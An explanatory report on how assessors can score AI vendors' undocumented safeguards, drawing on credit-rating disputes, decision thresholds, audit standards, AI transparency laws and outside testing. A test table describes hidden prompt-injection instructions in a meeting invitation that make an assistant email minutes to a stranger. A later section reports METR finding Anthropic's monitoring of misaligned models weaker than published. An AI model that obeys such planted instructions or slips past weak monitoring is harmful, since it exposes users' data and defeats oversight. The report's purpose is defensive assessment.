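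Default records also have weaknesses. A low grade makes borrowing more expensive, which could push a company into the default that the grade predicted and so hide excessive harshness. The result for banks is more striking because it appeared despite this possible effect. But governments sometimes rescue failing banks, and a rescue can prevent a default even when the original grade was right.

Defaults are also rare, so it takes many companies to test a grade. Suppose 2 percent of the companies with a certain grade default each year. If an agency gives that grade to 200 companies without being asked, and the grade is right, about four should default in a year. If only one does, the agency may have been too harsh, but a correct grade would still result in one default or none 9 percent of the time. With only 40 insurers, a researcher could learn almost nothing from one year of defaults.

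Byoun, Fulkerson and colleagues (2014), however, found in *Are unsolicited ratings biased?* that companies' shares performed poorly over the long run after an agency announced a new unsolicited rating, but not after a new solicited one. They consider this inconsistent with the view that unsolicited ratings are too low. It suggests that the ratings contained bad news that investors were slow to take in. But a rating can contain real bad news and still exaggerate it, and share prices measure default risk only indirectly.

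The low grades were probably deserved in many cases but too harsh for banks. These results don't show why an agency was harsh. Comparing a company's grades before and after it starts paying wouldn't show this either, because the company usually starts sharing private information at the same time. It would be better to compare companies that paid with companies that participated fully without paying.

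### Moody's and Hannover Re

The best-known accusation of pressure comes from Hannover Re. The main account is a November 2004 Washington Post article by Alec Klein, which the Senate Banking Committee reprinted in its hearing record.

In 1998 Moody's wrote to Hannover Re that it would rate the company for free, and suggested it looked forward to the day Hannover Re would pay. Hannover Re was already paying S&P and A.M. Best, an agency that specializes in insurers, and declined. Its finance chief at the time, Herbert Haas, recalled a Moody's official saying that paying "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Within weeks Moody's rated Hannover Re's financial strength at Aa2, one step below S&P's grade. The press release didn't mention that Hannover Re had not participated.

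Moody's lowered Hannover Re's grade in 2001, and that autumn a Moody's official again tried to sell the company its services. The chairman refused. Two months later, Moody's lowered the grade by two more steps. In March 2003 it lowered the grade by another two, to Baa1, and cut the company's debt to junk. The company lost about $175 million in market value within hours. S&P's grade was then five steps higher than Moody's.

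Moody's declined to discuss Hannover Re with the Post, but it had published the reasons for its rating. It considered the company's debts and other commitments high for its capital, and was concerned about how much other insurers owed Hannover Re for their share of claims. Hannover Re replied that companies rated A or higher by S&P owed 89 percent of that money. It called Moody's rating "considerably less well-founded" than those of agencies with access to its management.

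Some later events support Moody's view. By April 2004, S&P and A.M. Best each graded Hannover Re one step lower than a year before (Hannover Re, 2004). Claims Journal's *Best Affirms Hannover Re, Subs Ratings; Revises Outlook to Stable* (2004) shows that A.M. Best, which had inside access, also thought the company relied heavily on money due from other insurers. A.M. Best still rated Hannover Re "Excellent", so the agencies disagreed mostly about how much this reliance mattered.

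Moody's also became more favorable while Hannover Re was still refusing to pay. It raised its outlook in April 2004, when the rating was still unsolicited. In December it began considering an upgrade. PropertyCasualty360's *Moody's Upgrade Possible For Hannover Re* (2004) reports that Moody's cited lower leverage and more capital. The upgrade followed in 2005 and raised the debt above junk status, according to Insurance Insider's *International News Digest* (2005). The review began only weeks after the Post's article, so a critic could suspect that bad publicity had helped prompt it.

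In 2003, Hannover Re itself attributed Moody's pessimism to a negative view of the entire insurance industry, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign against one company.

The American bank Northern Trust also said that agencies had billed it for ratings it never requested, and that it had sometimes paid to preserve goodwill. A Colorado school district sued Moody's over an unsolicited rating, but a judge dismissed the case in 1997 because the First Amendment protected Moody's opinions. The Justice Department investigated Moody's unsolicited ratings in 1996 and took no action on them, but it fined the company $195,000 in 2001 for destroying documents during the investigation.

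It seems clear that Moody's used unsolicited ratings to find customers. The evidence that it lowered Hannover Re's grade because the company refused to pay is much weaker, and comes largely from the timing and the recollections of people at Hannover Re and rival agencies. Moody's estimated that under 1 percent of its ratings were unsolicited. That could mean the practice was unimportant, or that most companies paid as soon as they received the letter.

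### From a voluntary code to European law

In December 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of about 100 national regulators, published a code of conduct for credit-rating agencies. Agencies could follow each provision or explain why they didn't. CESR (2005), a committee of European regulators, advised the European Union to rely on the code for the time being instead of passing a law.

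Moody's supported this and said the code already dealt with concerns about unsolicited ratings, quoting a provision that ratings should rest on "a thorough analysis of all relevant information available to the CRA" (credit-rating agency). An agency could satisfy that wording by carefully analyzing very little information. IOSCO revised the code in 2008 and 2015. The introduction to the current version, IOSCO's *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2015), says its principles aim to promote "informed, independent analyses and opinions".

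The European Union passed a binding regulation on credit-rating agencies in 2009, after the financial crisis, and has since amended it. An AI assessor could copy most of the following rules from the current text.

| What the regulation requires | What an AI assessor could do |
|---|---|
| "Unsolicited credit ratings shall be identified as such", in a distinct color | Put a mark next to the score itself |
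| The agency states whether the company took part, and whether the agency had access to its "accounts, management and other relevant internal documents" | State separately whether the vendor replied and whether the assessor saw internal evidence |
| The agency states whether it finds the quality of its information satisfactory and how far it verified what the company provided | Publish a confidence grade and list the claims it checked |
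| The agency explains best-case and worst-case ratings | Publish a score range |
| The agency tells the company its main reasons at least a full working day before publication, so the company can point out errors | Send the vendor its draft score and a list of blanks |
| The agency gives full reasons if it discontinues a rating | Explain why a vendor has disappeared from a ranking |

The separate statements about participation and access are useful because they distinguish cases that would all be called "unsolicited". A vendor might answer an assessor's survey, as five companies did for the Future of Life Institute, without showing anyone an internal document. Another might give a reviewer extensive private evidence, as Anthropic did for METR. Readers should not mistake survey answers for access to such evidence.

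A full working day is also very little time to correct a complicated AI assessment, though it is more than the hour or less that Moody's said it typically gave companies in 2005. Staufer and colleagues gave AI companies four weeks, but few responded.

### When an agency must decline to rate

Under the regulation, an agency also "shall refrain from issuing a credit rating or withdraw an existing rating" if a lack of reliable data or the quality of the information raises serious questions about whether it can provide a credible rating. The agency itself decides when this applies, and the regulation sets no minimum amount of data.

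Moody's told the Senate committee that it already followed such a rule. But critics said agencies also used withdrawal to collect fees. A banker who advised a poor school district told the Post that S&P had given the district a choice between paying $5,000 and losing all its S&P ratings. The district paid because investors might have read a withdrawal as a bad sign. S&P said it withdrew ratings only when it did not have enough information.

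Investors expect a large borrower to have a credit rating and notice when it loses one, but few buyers expect an AI vendor to have a safety score, so they may not notice when one is missing. An assessor who declines to rate a vendor should therefore still list it, with a label such as "too little information to rate" and an account of what is missing.

An assessor can also decline to rate part of a product. For the hypothetical meeting assistant, the assessor could score the four safeguards that anyone with an account can test and give no score for how the vendor handles stored recordings. This would be more informative than refusing to rate the whole product, and less misleading than a total score that depends mostly on how the assessor treats missing information.

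An assessor that scores vendors from public information and then sells them a private review has the same incentive that critics saw at Moody's in the Hannover Re dispute, even if every low score is fair. It could refuse to sell reviews to the vendors it scores. If it does sell them, it could publish the average scores of paying and nonpaying vendors and show which points came from private evidence. The European rules require only an annual list of ratings with the share that were unsolicited.

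### A missing safeguard may never show

Credit-rating agencies eventually find out how their ratings performed, because lenders have good reason to notice when a company doesn't pay them on time. The European regulation requires agencies to publish default rates for each grade every six months, so readers can see whether companies with low grades default more often.

A missing AI safeguard has no such due date. A vendor with no retention limit can keep recordings for ten years without any customer finding out. If someone steals them, an investigation may show that the vendor should have deleted them long before, but most vendors will never undergo one.

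Public incidents could make the zero rule look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 vendors publish nothing about how long they keep recordings, and 23 of them have a limit anyway. Over five years, three of the other 77 leak old recordings. An assessor who checks the zeros against these leaks will find that all three were correct. The assessor won't see the 23 wrong zeros, because deleting recordings on time produces no news. Default statistics, by contrast, count low-rated borrowers that repay their debts as well as those that default.

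## When to act as if a safeguard were absent

A buyer usually has to choose a product before anyone finds out whether an undocumented safeguard exists. The buyer can rely on the safeguard or act as if it were absent, and the better choice depends on how likely the safeguard is to exist and how bad each mistake would be. A buyer who believes a safeguard probably exists can therefore still be right to act as if it didn't.

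### Comparing the two mistakes

Let *q* be the probability that the safeguard exists, estimated as described earlier. Let *L* be the loss from relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist, and *C* the loss from treating a real safeguard as absent. Both measure how much worse off the buyer is than if it had made the right choice.

A buyer who relies on the safeguard is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L*. A buyer who acts as if it were absent is wrong with probability *q*, at an expected cost of *qC*. Acting as if the safeguard were absent is better when *qC* is less than (1 − *q*)*L*, which is the same as:

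q < L / (L + C)

Suppose a hospital wants to use a transcription tool whose vendor has published nothing about how long it keeps recordings. A leak of old recordings would cost the hospital $10 million, and a leak is 1 percentage point more likely without a retention limit, so a missing limit costs $100,000 on average. The hospital can avoid that loss by spending $10,000 to remove patients' names before uploading recordings. If the limit exists, the hospital has wasted the $10,000, so *C* is $10,000. If the limit doesn't exist and the hospital has relied on it, the hospital loses $100,000 on average but saves $10,000, so *L* is $90,000.

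*L* is nine times *C*, so the threshold is 0.9. If few vendors announce their limits, *q* might be 0.51, as in an earlier example. The limit then probably exists, but the hospital should still remove the names, because relying on the limit would cost it $49,000 on average, almost five times the price of removing them.

Suppose a copywriter uses a writing tool for advertisements that her clients will publish within weeks. A missing limit would cost her $250 on average, and switching to a tool with a documented limit would cost $200. *C* is therefore $200 and *L* is $50, a quarter of *C*, so the threshold is 0.2. Even if most vendors announce their limits and *q* is only 0.23, she should keep using the tool. The limit probably doesn't exist, but relying on it costs her $192.50 on average, slightly less than switching.

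Her decision depends on what else she could do. If she could avoid the same loss for $50 by keeping clients' unreleased plans out of the tool, *C* would fall to $50, *L* would rise to $200 and the threshold would be 0.8, so she should take the precaution. A cheap precaution can justify acting as if a safeguard were absent even when little is at stake.

The hospital's 90 percent threshold is hard for any vendor to meet. Silence doesn't normally make a safeguard more likely, so the hospital could rely on a silent vendor only if more than 90 percent of similar vendors had the safeguard. A published promise may not be enough either. In the earlier example, a plain promise to train on recordings only with permission had an 85 percent chance of being true. A buyer with that much at stake needs better evidence whether or not the vendor has published a promise.

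The rule also assumes that the buyer counts everyone's losses. Patients suffer most of the harm if their recordings leak, so a hospital that counts only its own fines and legal bills will set *L* too low. A regulator should include the patients' losses.

### Why one public score can't serve both users

An assessor who publishes one score doesn't know how much a wrong decision would harm the hospital or the copywriter. At any *q* between 0.2 and 0.9, the copywriter should use the tool and the hospital should avoid it, so a score that leads both to the same decision is wrong for one of them.

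Rearranging the rule shows which buyers should act as if the safeguard were absent at a given probability.

| Probability that the safeguard exists | Act as if it were absent when *L* is more than |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.08 times *C* |
| 0.23 | 0.3 times *C* |
| 0.51 | About the same as *C* |
| 0.92 | 12 times *C* |

The zero rule is fairly good advice when *q* is 0.23. Every buyer whose potential loss is more than 30 percent of the cost of caution should then act as if the safeguard were absent, and that probably includes most businesses with confidential files. The rule is poor advice when *q* is 0.92, because only buyers with a great deal at stake should follow it. Customers who block applications below a certain Cloudflare score apply one cutoff to vendors and uses that need different ones.

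Better estimates of *q* help some buyers more than others. The earlier estimates for a silent vendor's retention limit ranged from 7 to 57 percent. The hospital should take precautions at any value in that range. The copywriter's threshold of 20 percent falls inside it, so she would benefit from a better estimate, but with $250 at stake she has little reason to pay for one. An assessor can help her by publishing the range and letting her supply her own *L* and *C*.

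### Who should have to prove it

Many people would object that buyers shouldn't have to estimate probabilities, because the vendor knows the answer. The vendor's engineers can look up the deletion setting in minutes, while an outsider may never be able to learn it. If it costs a vendor $1,000 to write and check a paragraph about retention, and 500 buyers would otherwise spend $200 each investigating, publishing it saves $99,000 overall. The vendor also created the product and profits from it. On this view, the vendor should bear the *burden of proof*, meaning that it loses the argument if nobody produces enough evidence.

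Some dangerous industries already work this way. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a *safety case* to a regulator. Stelling and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For advanced AI, a developer typically argues that its model is incapable of serious harm, that controls would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. If the argument has a gap, the developer has to fill it. For example, if the safety case doesn't cover access to model weights, the regulator can withhold approval without showing that access is uncontrolled.

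The burden of proof is closely related to the decision threshold. In most civil lawsuits, the party with the burden wins if its claim is more likely true than not. That threshold of about 0.5 makes sense if mistakes in either direction are equally bad, as when *L* equals *C*. The hospital, at 0.9, demands much stronger proof than a civil court would.

### Undocumented work in financial audits

Auditors of company accounts have argued about a rule very like the zero rule. In 2003 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, proposed a "rebuttable presumption", adapted from California law, that auditors had not done any work they had no record of. The PCAOB describes the dispute in its background to *AS 1215* (2004), its standard on audit records.

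Some commenters feared that courts elsewhere would adopt the presumption. Others complained that it would be impossible to rebut in practice, because an auditor could not do so by explaining the work orally. Some also objected to writing down every conversation and passing thought.

The PCAOB dropped the phrase but kept much of the substance. It says a missing record "casts doubt as to whether the necessary work was done". Under the version of *AS 1215* that takes effect on December 15, 2026, an auditor whose records suggest that work may be missing must still show, with "persuasive other evidence", that the work done was sufficient. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't enough on its own. For a retention limit, the equivalent would be to accept dated deletion logs but not a salesperson's assurance.

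The standard also treats poor documentation as a violation in itself, even if the auditor did the work. An auditor who did the work can add the missing record with a date, a name and a reason, but one who can't show that it was done must follow a separate standard for deficient audits. AI assessors could likewise criticize a vendor for failing to document a safeguard without claiming that the safeguard doesn't exist.

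But auditors know in advance what they must record and have 14 days after releasing their report to complete the file. PCAOB inspectors can then read the file, which the public never sees. An AI vendor, by contrast, may not have been told what to put on its website, and its best evidence may be in a private file that the assessor can't open.

### When courts hold missing evidence against someone

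Courts sometimes infer that evidence a party failed to produce would have hurt its case, which is called an *adverse inference*. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Graves v. United States* (1893) for witnesses whom one side was in a special position to call. This precedent would appeal to anyone who wants to treat a vendor's silence as an admission.

Courts attach conditions to the inference, however. In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), the English Court of Appeal required the party asking for the inference to first offer some evidence of its own, even if weak. If the other side has a good reason for its silence, the court may not draw it. American federal courts are stricter about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell a jury to presume that such records were unfavorable only after finding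 that the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them.

In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), a postman alleged racial discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs. His employer did not call the decision-makers as witnesses. The UK Supreme Court held that the employment tribunal was entitled not to draw an adverse inference from their absence, and that the postman still had to prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination.

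An omission from a vendor's website would seldom meet these conditions. The assessor may have no evidence of a problem, and the vendor may not know that anyone wants an answer. Suppose instead that a customer makes a data request and receives conversations that are two years old. If the customer then asks the vendor in writing whether it has a retention limit, and the vendor refuses to answer and gives no reason, the case for an adverse inference is much stronger.

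### What an assessor can say without proof

An outside assessor also lacks a court's power to demand documents. A litigant who withholds evidence has usually received a formal request for it, and a judge can punish a refusal. If the assessor can't compel an answer and hasn't asked for one, the vendor's silence is weak evidence that the safeguard is absent.

A vendor can prove that a safeguard exists without publishing it, for example by showing its deletion logs to an auditor or putting a retention limit in a customer's contract. Stelling and colleagues generally favor public commitments, but they accept that outside audits can hold a company accountable without firm public promises, and they give credit for this in some of their criteria. A vendor that has privately satisfied every customer has arguably met its burden of proof toward them, even if it has published nothing.

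The most serious difficulty is that "this vendor has no retention limit" is a factual claim, which could be false and drive away the vendor's customers. A court protected Moody's credit ratings as opinions, but an assessor would find it harder to use that defense for a specific statement that the vendor could disprove by opening a settings page. "We found no published retention limit on December 5, 2026" is true whether or not the limit exists, and gives a cautious buyer nearly as much reason to ask for one.

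The burden-of-proof argument therefore justifies withholding points for undocumented safeguards and refusing, as a buyer, to proceed without evidence. It doesn't justify reporting that the safeguards are absent. A verdict of "not proved" is enough for a buyer who can choose another product.

### What four laws require

When a law requires a vendor to publish specific information, the vendor knows what readers expect and risks a penalty for saying nothing. Three American states and the European Union have passed such laws for AI, though much of the information they require goes only to officials or customers.

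The state laws apply to *frontier developers*, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized".

| Law | What companies must publish | What goes only to authorities or customers | Dates |
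|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework from each large developer, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from using models internally | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, with most incidents reported within 72 hours | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus an annual audit report with redactions | The same, with most incidents reported within 72 hours | In force from January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028 |
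| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data for general-purpose models, and basic facts about most stand-alone high-risk systems in a database | Technical documentation and serious-incident reports for authorities, and instructions for businesses that use or build on the AI | General-purpose model duties since August 2, 2025 (2027 for older models); high-risk duties from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

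California's law exempts incident reports and internal-risk assessments from public-records requests, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. The state's attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and on March 27, 2026 signed an amendment that rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover in detail, including how the company protects unreleased model weights and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model. A state office receives the confidential reports and may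 add publication requirements by regulation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same ten subjects. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and let the auditor read unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Even the copy that state officials can request may contain redactions. The Act sets no later starting date for the reports that accompany new models, so they appear to be due from January 2027, a year before the framework.

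These dates could still change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of EU amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for many high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring and some medical devices (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Those rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association.

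Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's rules by following a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues note that the code requires these companies to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas California requires them to publish theirs. They list Mistral among six companies that had promised in 2024 to publish a framework but had not done so. Mistral has signed the code, so regulators may have a framework that the public can't read. An assessor can therefore say that Mistral broke its promise to publish a framework, but can't conclude that it doesn't have one.

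### How a legal duty changes what silence means

A law can require companies to have a safeguard, to publish information about it, or both. An assessor who finds no documentation should think the safeguard more likely to exist if the law requires companies to have it, but less likely if the law requires them to publish information about it. The table uses the earlier formula and assumes that the search is perfect and that most companies obey the law.

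| What the law requires | Share of vendors with the safeguard | Share of those that announce it | Probability that a silent vendor has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| Publication by any vendor that has the safeguard | 60% | 98% | 3% |
| The safeguard, but no publication | 95% | 30% | 93% |
| Both | 95% | 98% | 28% |

If a law requires a safeguard but not its documentation, even the hospital could rely on a vendor that doesn't document it, though only barely. Since August 2026, for example, the EU has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. A company can tell users this on the screen without mentioning it in any document, so the 21 agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented default may now be more likely to identify themselves as AI.

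If a law requires publication, a company's silence is much stronger evidence that a safeguard is absent, but only for the companies and subjects the law covers. A large frontier developer with no published framework is already breaking California's law, and an assessor can reasonably suspect that it has no framework at all. The vendor of the hypothetical meeting assistant almost certainly doesn't train models of that size, so none of the three state laws requires it to publish anything. The ten subjects in New York's and Illinois's laws also don't include how long a company keeps customers' files.

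The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to tell people how long they will store personal data or, if that isn't possible, how they will decide. This may be why few of the privacy policies in Cybernews's ranking left out data retention, though most were vague about it. A company can respond to a legal duty like this by mentioning retention without giving a deadline.

The state laws allow similar vagueness. New York and Illinois require a developer to describe its cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, but not to list every control. A framework could satisfy the law without mentioning a program to detect insider threats, so an assessor couldn't conclude from the omission that the company has no such program. Some companies may also prefer to risk a fine than make an embarrassing disclosure, since a first violation costs at most $1 million in both states, less than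 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

Under the New York and Illinois laws, a developer that removes information from its published documents to protect trade secrets or security must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without undermining that protection. Readers can then distinguish deliberate omissions from ordinary gaps. The laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This should make false claims of having a safeguard less common, though the prohibition covers only risks such as mass deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

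An assessor also has to track when disclosures become mandatory. If a large developer publishes no independent audit in December 2026, readers learn little about whether it has had one, because none of the three states will require it yet. Once the company's first Illinois audit report is due, a missing report will suggest that the company either skipped the audit or broke the law by not publishing the report.

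In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these laws but did not use them to set grades. It could also mark each blank as "publication required by law" or "no duty to publish". Where the law requires publication, the assessor can accurately report that the company failed to publish the document, which is a serious criticism even if the safeguard exists.

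## Asking, testing and confidential review

Even where no law requires a vendor to publish anything, an assessor can get some of the missing information before scoring the safeguards. The assessor can ask the vendor, test the product, or read private evidence under a confidentiality agreement. Asking is easiest, but vendors often don't answer.

### A fair way to ask

A fair procedure would look something like this:

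1. Send the draft score to a named person who handles security or policy, and check that it arrived. List every blank and say what evidence would fill it.
2. Set a deadline that leaves the vendor time to consult its engineers and lawyers, and send a reminder before it passes.
3. Publish the reply next to the score and say which points it changed.
4. If no reply comes, record that separately from the blank itself, for example as "no public statement found; asked November 2, no reply by November 30".
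5. Keep accepting corrections after publication, and mark a score as disputed while checking one, as security raters do.

The AI Agent Index followed much of this. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to reply, worked their comments into the final version, and kept a correction form open afterward. But only 23 percent of companies replied, and 4 of 30 replied in substance, so many blanks remained. According to the index's *Further Details*, 25 of the 30 agents still had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing.

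An earlier attempt went worse. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, the ranking that SaferAI compared with its own, sent questions to several AI companies and waited a week. Its author could not reach Microsoft. One employee of another company replied in a personal capacity but answered none of the questions. The author admitted not trying hard, and few companies would answer some of the questions, such as what Anthropic owes its investors, without their lawyers. After the questions went online, an Anthropic employee sent corrections and clarified a couple of policies, and Anthropic's score rose from 45 to 48. No other company had sent anything substantive by then.

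Asking can work much better when the vendor is already cooperating. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made it more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. The answers were still only OpenAI's statements, but METR could consider them alongside its own test results.

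### What a missing reply adds to silence

A vendor's silence in response to a direct question about a safeguard is stronger evidence that the safeguard is absent than its omission from the vendor's website, provided the question reached the right person. How much stronger depends on what share of vendors with the safeguard would have answered.

Suppose a silent vendor has a 23 percent chance of having a retention limit, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that one in ten vendors without a limit would admit it if asked, and that nobody lies.

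| Share of vendors with a limit that would reply and say so | Probability that a vendor has a limit if it doesn't reply |
|---|---|
| 13% | 22% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 90% | 3% |

The 13 percent is roughly the agent index's rate of substantive comments, and at that rate a missing reply is almost no evidence about the safeguard. The 90 percent might be realistic for a vendor that could lose a large contract, so a hospital's purchasing officer can learn far more from an unanswered email than an academic can.

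A vendor that doesn't reply has passed up a chance to correct the record. An assessor can fairly criticize that, and the silence weakens any later complaint that the score was unfair.

### When asking pays

A buyer can calculate the most that an answer could be worth. In the hospital example, relying on a missing limit cost $90,000 (*L*) and an unnecessary precaution cost $10,000 (*C*). With *q* at 0.23, the hospital should remove patients' names before uploading recordings. This wastes $10,000 if the limit exists, so a truthful answer would save the hospital an expected 0.23 × $10,000 = $2,300.

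In general, a truthful answer is worth the smaller of *qC* and (1 − *q*)*L*, because the buyer will already have chosen the action with the lower expected loss. For the copywriter in the other example, *L* was $50 and *C* was $200.

| Probability that the limit exists | Value of a truthful answer to the hospital | Value to the copywriter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | $700 | $14.00 |
| 0.23 | $2,300 | $38.50 |
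| 0.51 | $5,100 | $24.50 |
| 0.90 | $9,000 | $5.00 |

An answer is most useful to a buyer who is close to undecided. The hospital is undecided at 0.9 and the copywriter at 0.2. If a buyer is nearly certain what to do, even a large possible loss may not justify much effort to get an answer.

These figures also assume that the vendor replies. If the chance of a useful reply is 4 in 30, the hospital's $2,300 falls to about $300, which still justifies an hour of someone's time. The copywriter's $38.50 falls to about $5, so she should spend no more than a few minutes on an email. If an assessor asked once and published the answer for 500 buyers in the hospital's position, the question would be worth about $150,000 at the same chance of a reply.

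False answers are a bigger problem for the hospital than for the copywriter. The hospital should rely on a "yes" only if it makes the limit more than 90 percent likely. Suppose every vendor with a limit would say yes. If more than about 3 percent of vendors without one would too, whether from dishonesty or confusion, the probability stays below 90 percent. The hospital should then remove the names whatever the vendor says, so asking doesn't help and it would need a contract or some proof. The copywriter plans to use the tool anyway, so only a "no" would change her mind, and vendors have little reason to give a false one.

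### What an outsider can test

A tester doesn't need the vendor to answer. As with security scans, though, testing works only for safeguards that affect something an outsider can observe. For the hypothetical meeting assistant, the tests might look like this:

| Safeguard | Test with an ordinary account | What the test can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Second login step | Switch it on, then try to log in with only the password | Whether support staff will turn it off for a caller with a good story |
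| Misuse filter | Send requests of the kind the vendor says it blocks | Requests the tester didn't think of |
| Protection against prompt injection | Put hidden instructions in a meeting invitation | New kinds of attack |
| Retention limit | Upload a recording and request the account's data after the deadline | Copies in backups or with subcontractors |
| Limits on which employees can open files | None | Everything |

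A single failed test can show that a protection is inadequate, but passing tests can't prove that it always works. If one hidden instruction makes the meeting assistant email its minutes to a stranger, the protection failed, whatever is written on the help page. If the product resists 100 attacks, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If it resists only 20, the rate could be as high as 14 percent. An attacker can also try a different kind of attack, which these figures don't cover.

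Website owners can check some of an AI agent's behavior without using the product. They can see from their own traffic whether the agent obeys *robots.txt*, a file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid, and whether it signs its requests cryptographically, which lets them confirm where a request came from. The AI Agent Index reports that browser agents often ignore robots.txt and that only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. These findings come from public information rather than experiments, so a few website owners could usefully check them.

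A test result also goes out of date. A vendor may loosen its misuse filter the week after a test without changing anything on its website. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low". The company's own disclosure, rather than an outside test, contradicted its earlier assessment.

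Regular outside tests might catch some such gaps sooner. Makers of antivirus software agreed on a harmless test file that every scanner should flag. AI companies could similarly publish a harmless phrase that their filters must block, so anyone could check daily that the filter was running. This wouldn't show that the filter catches real attempts at misuse, and it would miss a gap that affected only some accounts.

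### What certificates and audit reports cover

Most safeguards that a tester can't reach leave records inside the company that an auditor can inspect. Many software vendors already hire auditors and share the results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. In the United States, the results usually come as a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

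A buyer should read the report, not just check for the badge. The report describes which systems the auditor examined, and these may not include a new AI feature. It also lists exceptions, which are cases where a control failed in the auditor's sample. A company can get a favorable opinion despite some of these failures. For the meeting assistant's retention limit, the buyer would look for a test in which the auditor picked old recordings and checked whether the vendor had deleted them.

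Certificates for AI management are easier to misread. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization governs its AI systems. RockCyber's *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), a guide for buyers, warns that such a framework sets out what to govern and doesn't prove a particular safeguard works. It also advises buyers to ask for the date of the underlying evidence instead of the date on the certificate, because enabling a new tool or replacing a safety classifier can change a system substantially between the two dates.

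### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale readers could use to judge how much an audit of a leading AI developer can establish.

| Level | What the auditors do | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for advanced AI |
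| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

According to RockCyber, an AAL-1 audit lasts a few weeks, while AAL-4 would require continuous verification.

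The AAL scale grades the audit rather than the company, so a company can do badly in an AAL-2 audit and well in an AAL-1 audit. A buyer should want to know both the result and the level. Even at the two feasible levels, a company could still mislead its auditors, as Enron misled the credit-rating agencies.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it, and because auditors learn little about how the rest of the system behaves by testing one component. They also want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, which few certificates do today. For example, a conclusion about a misuse filter would expire when the vendor replaced the filter.

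### When private evidence looks worse than the public record

Unpublished evidence can lower a vendor's score, though people who defend silent vendors often assume it would help. The clearest recent example concerns a safeguard that Anthropic had documented at length. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. It covers automated checks after the fact, measures that block an action before it happens, and important limitations.

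Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's report for METR. It contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

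An assessor with only the public version would probably have given the monitoring too much credit. The assessor could tell from the published description that the monitoring existed, but not how well it worked.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic have had similar results. In May 2026, after seeing nonpublic material, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

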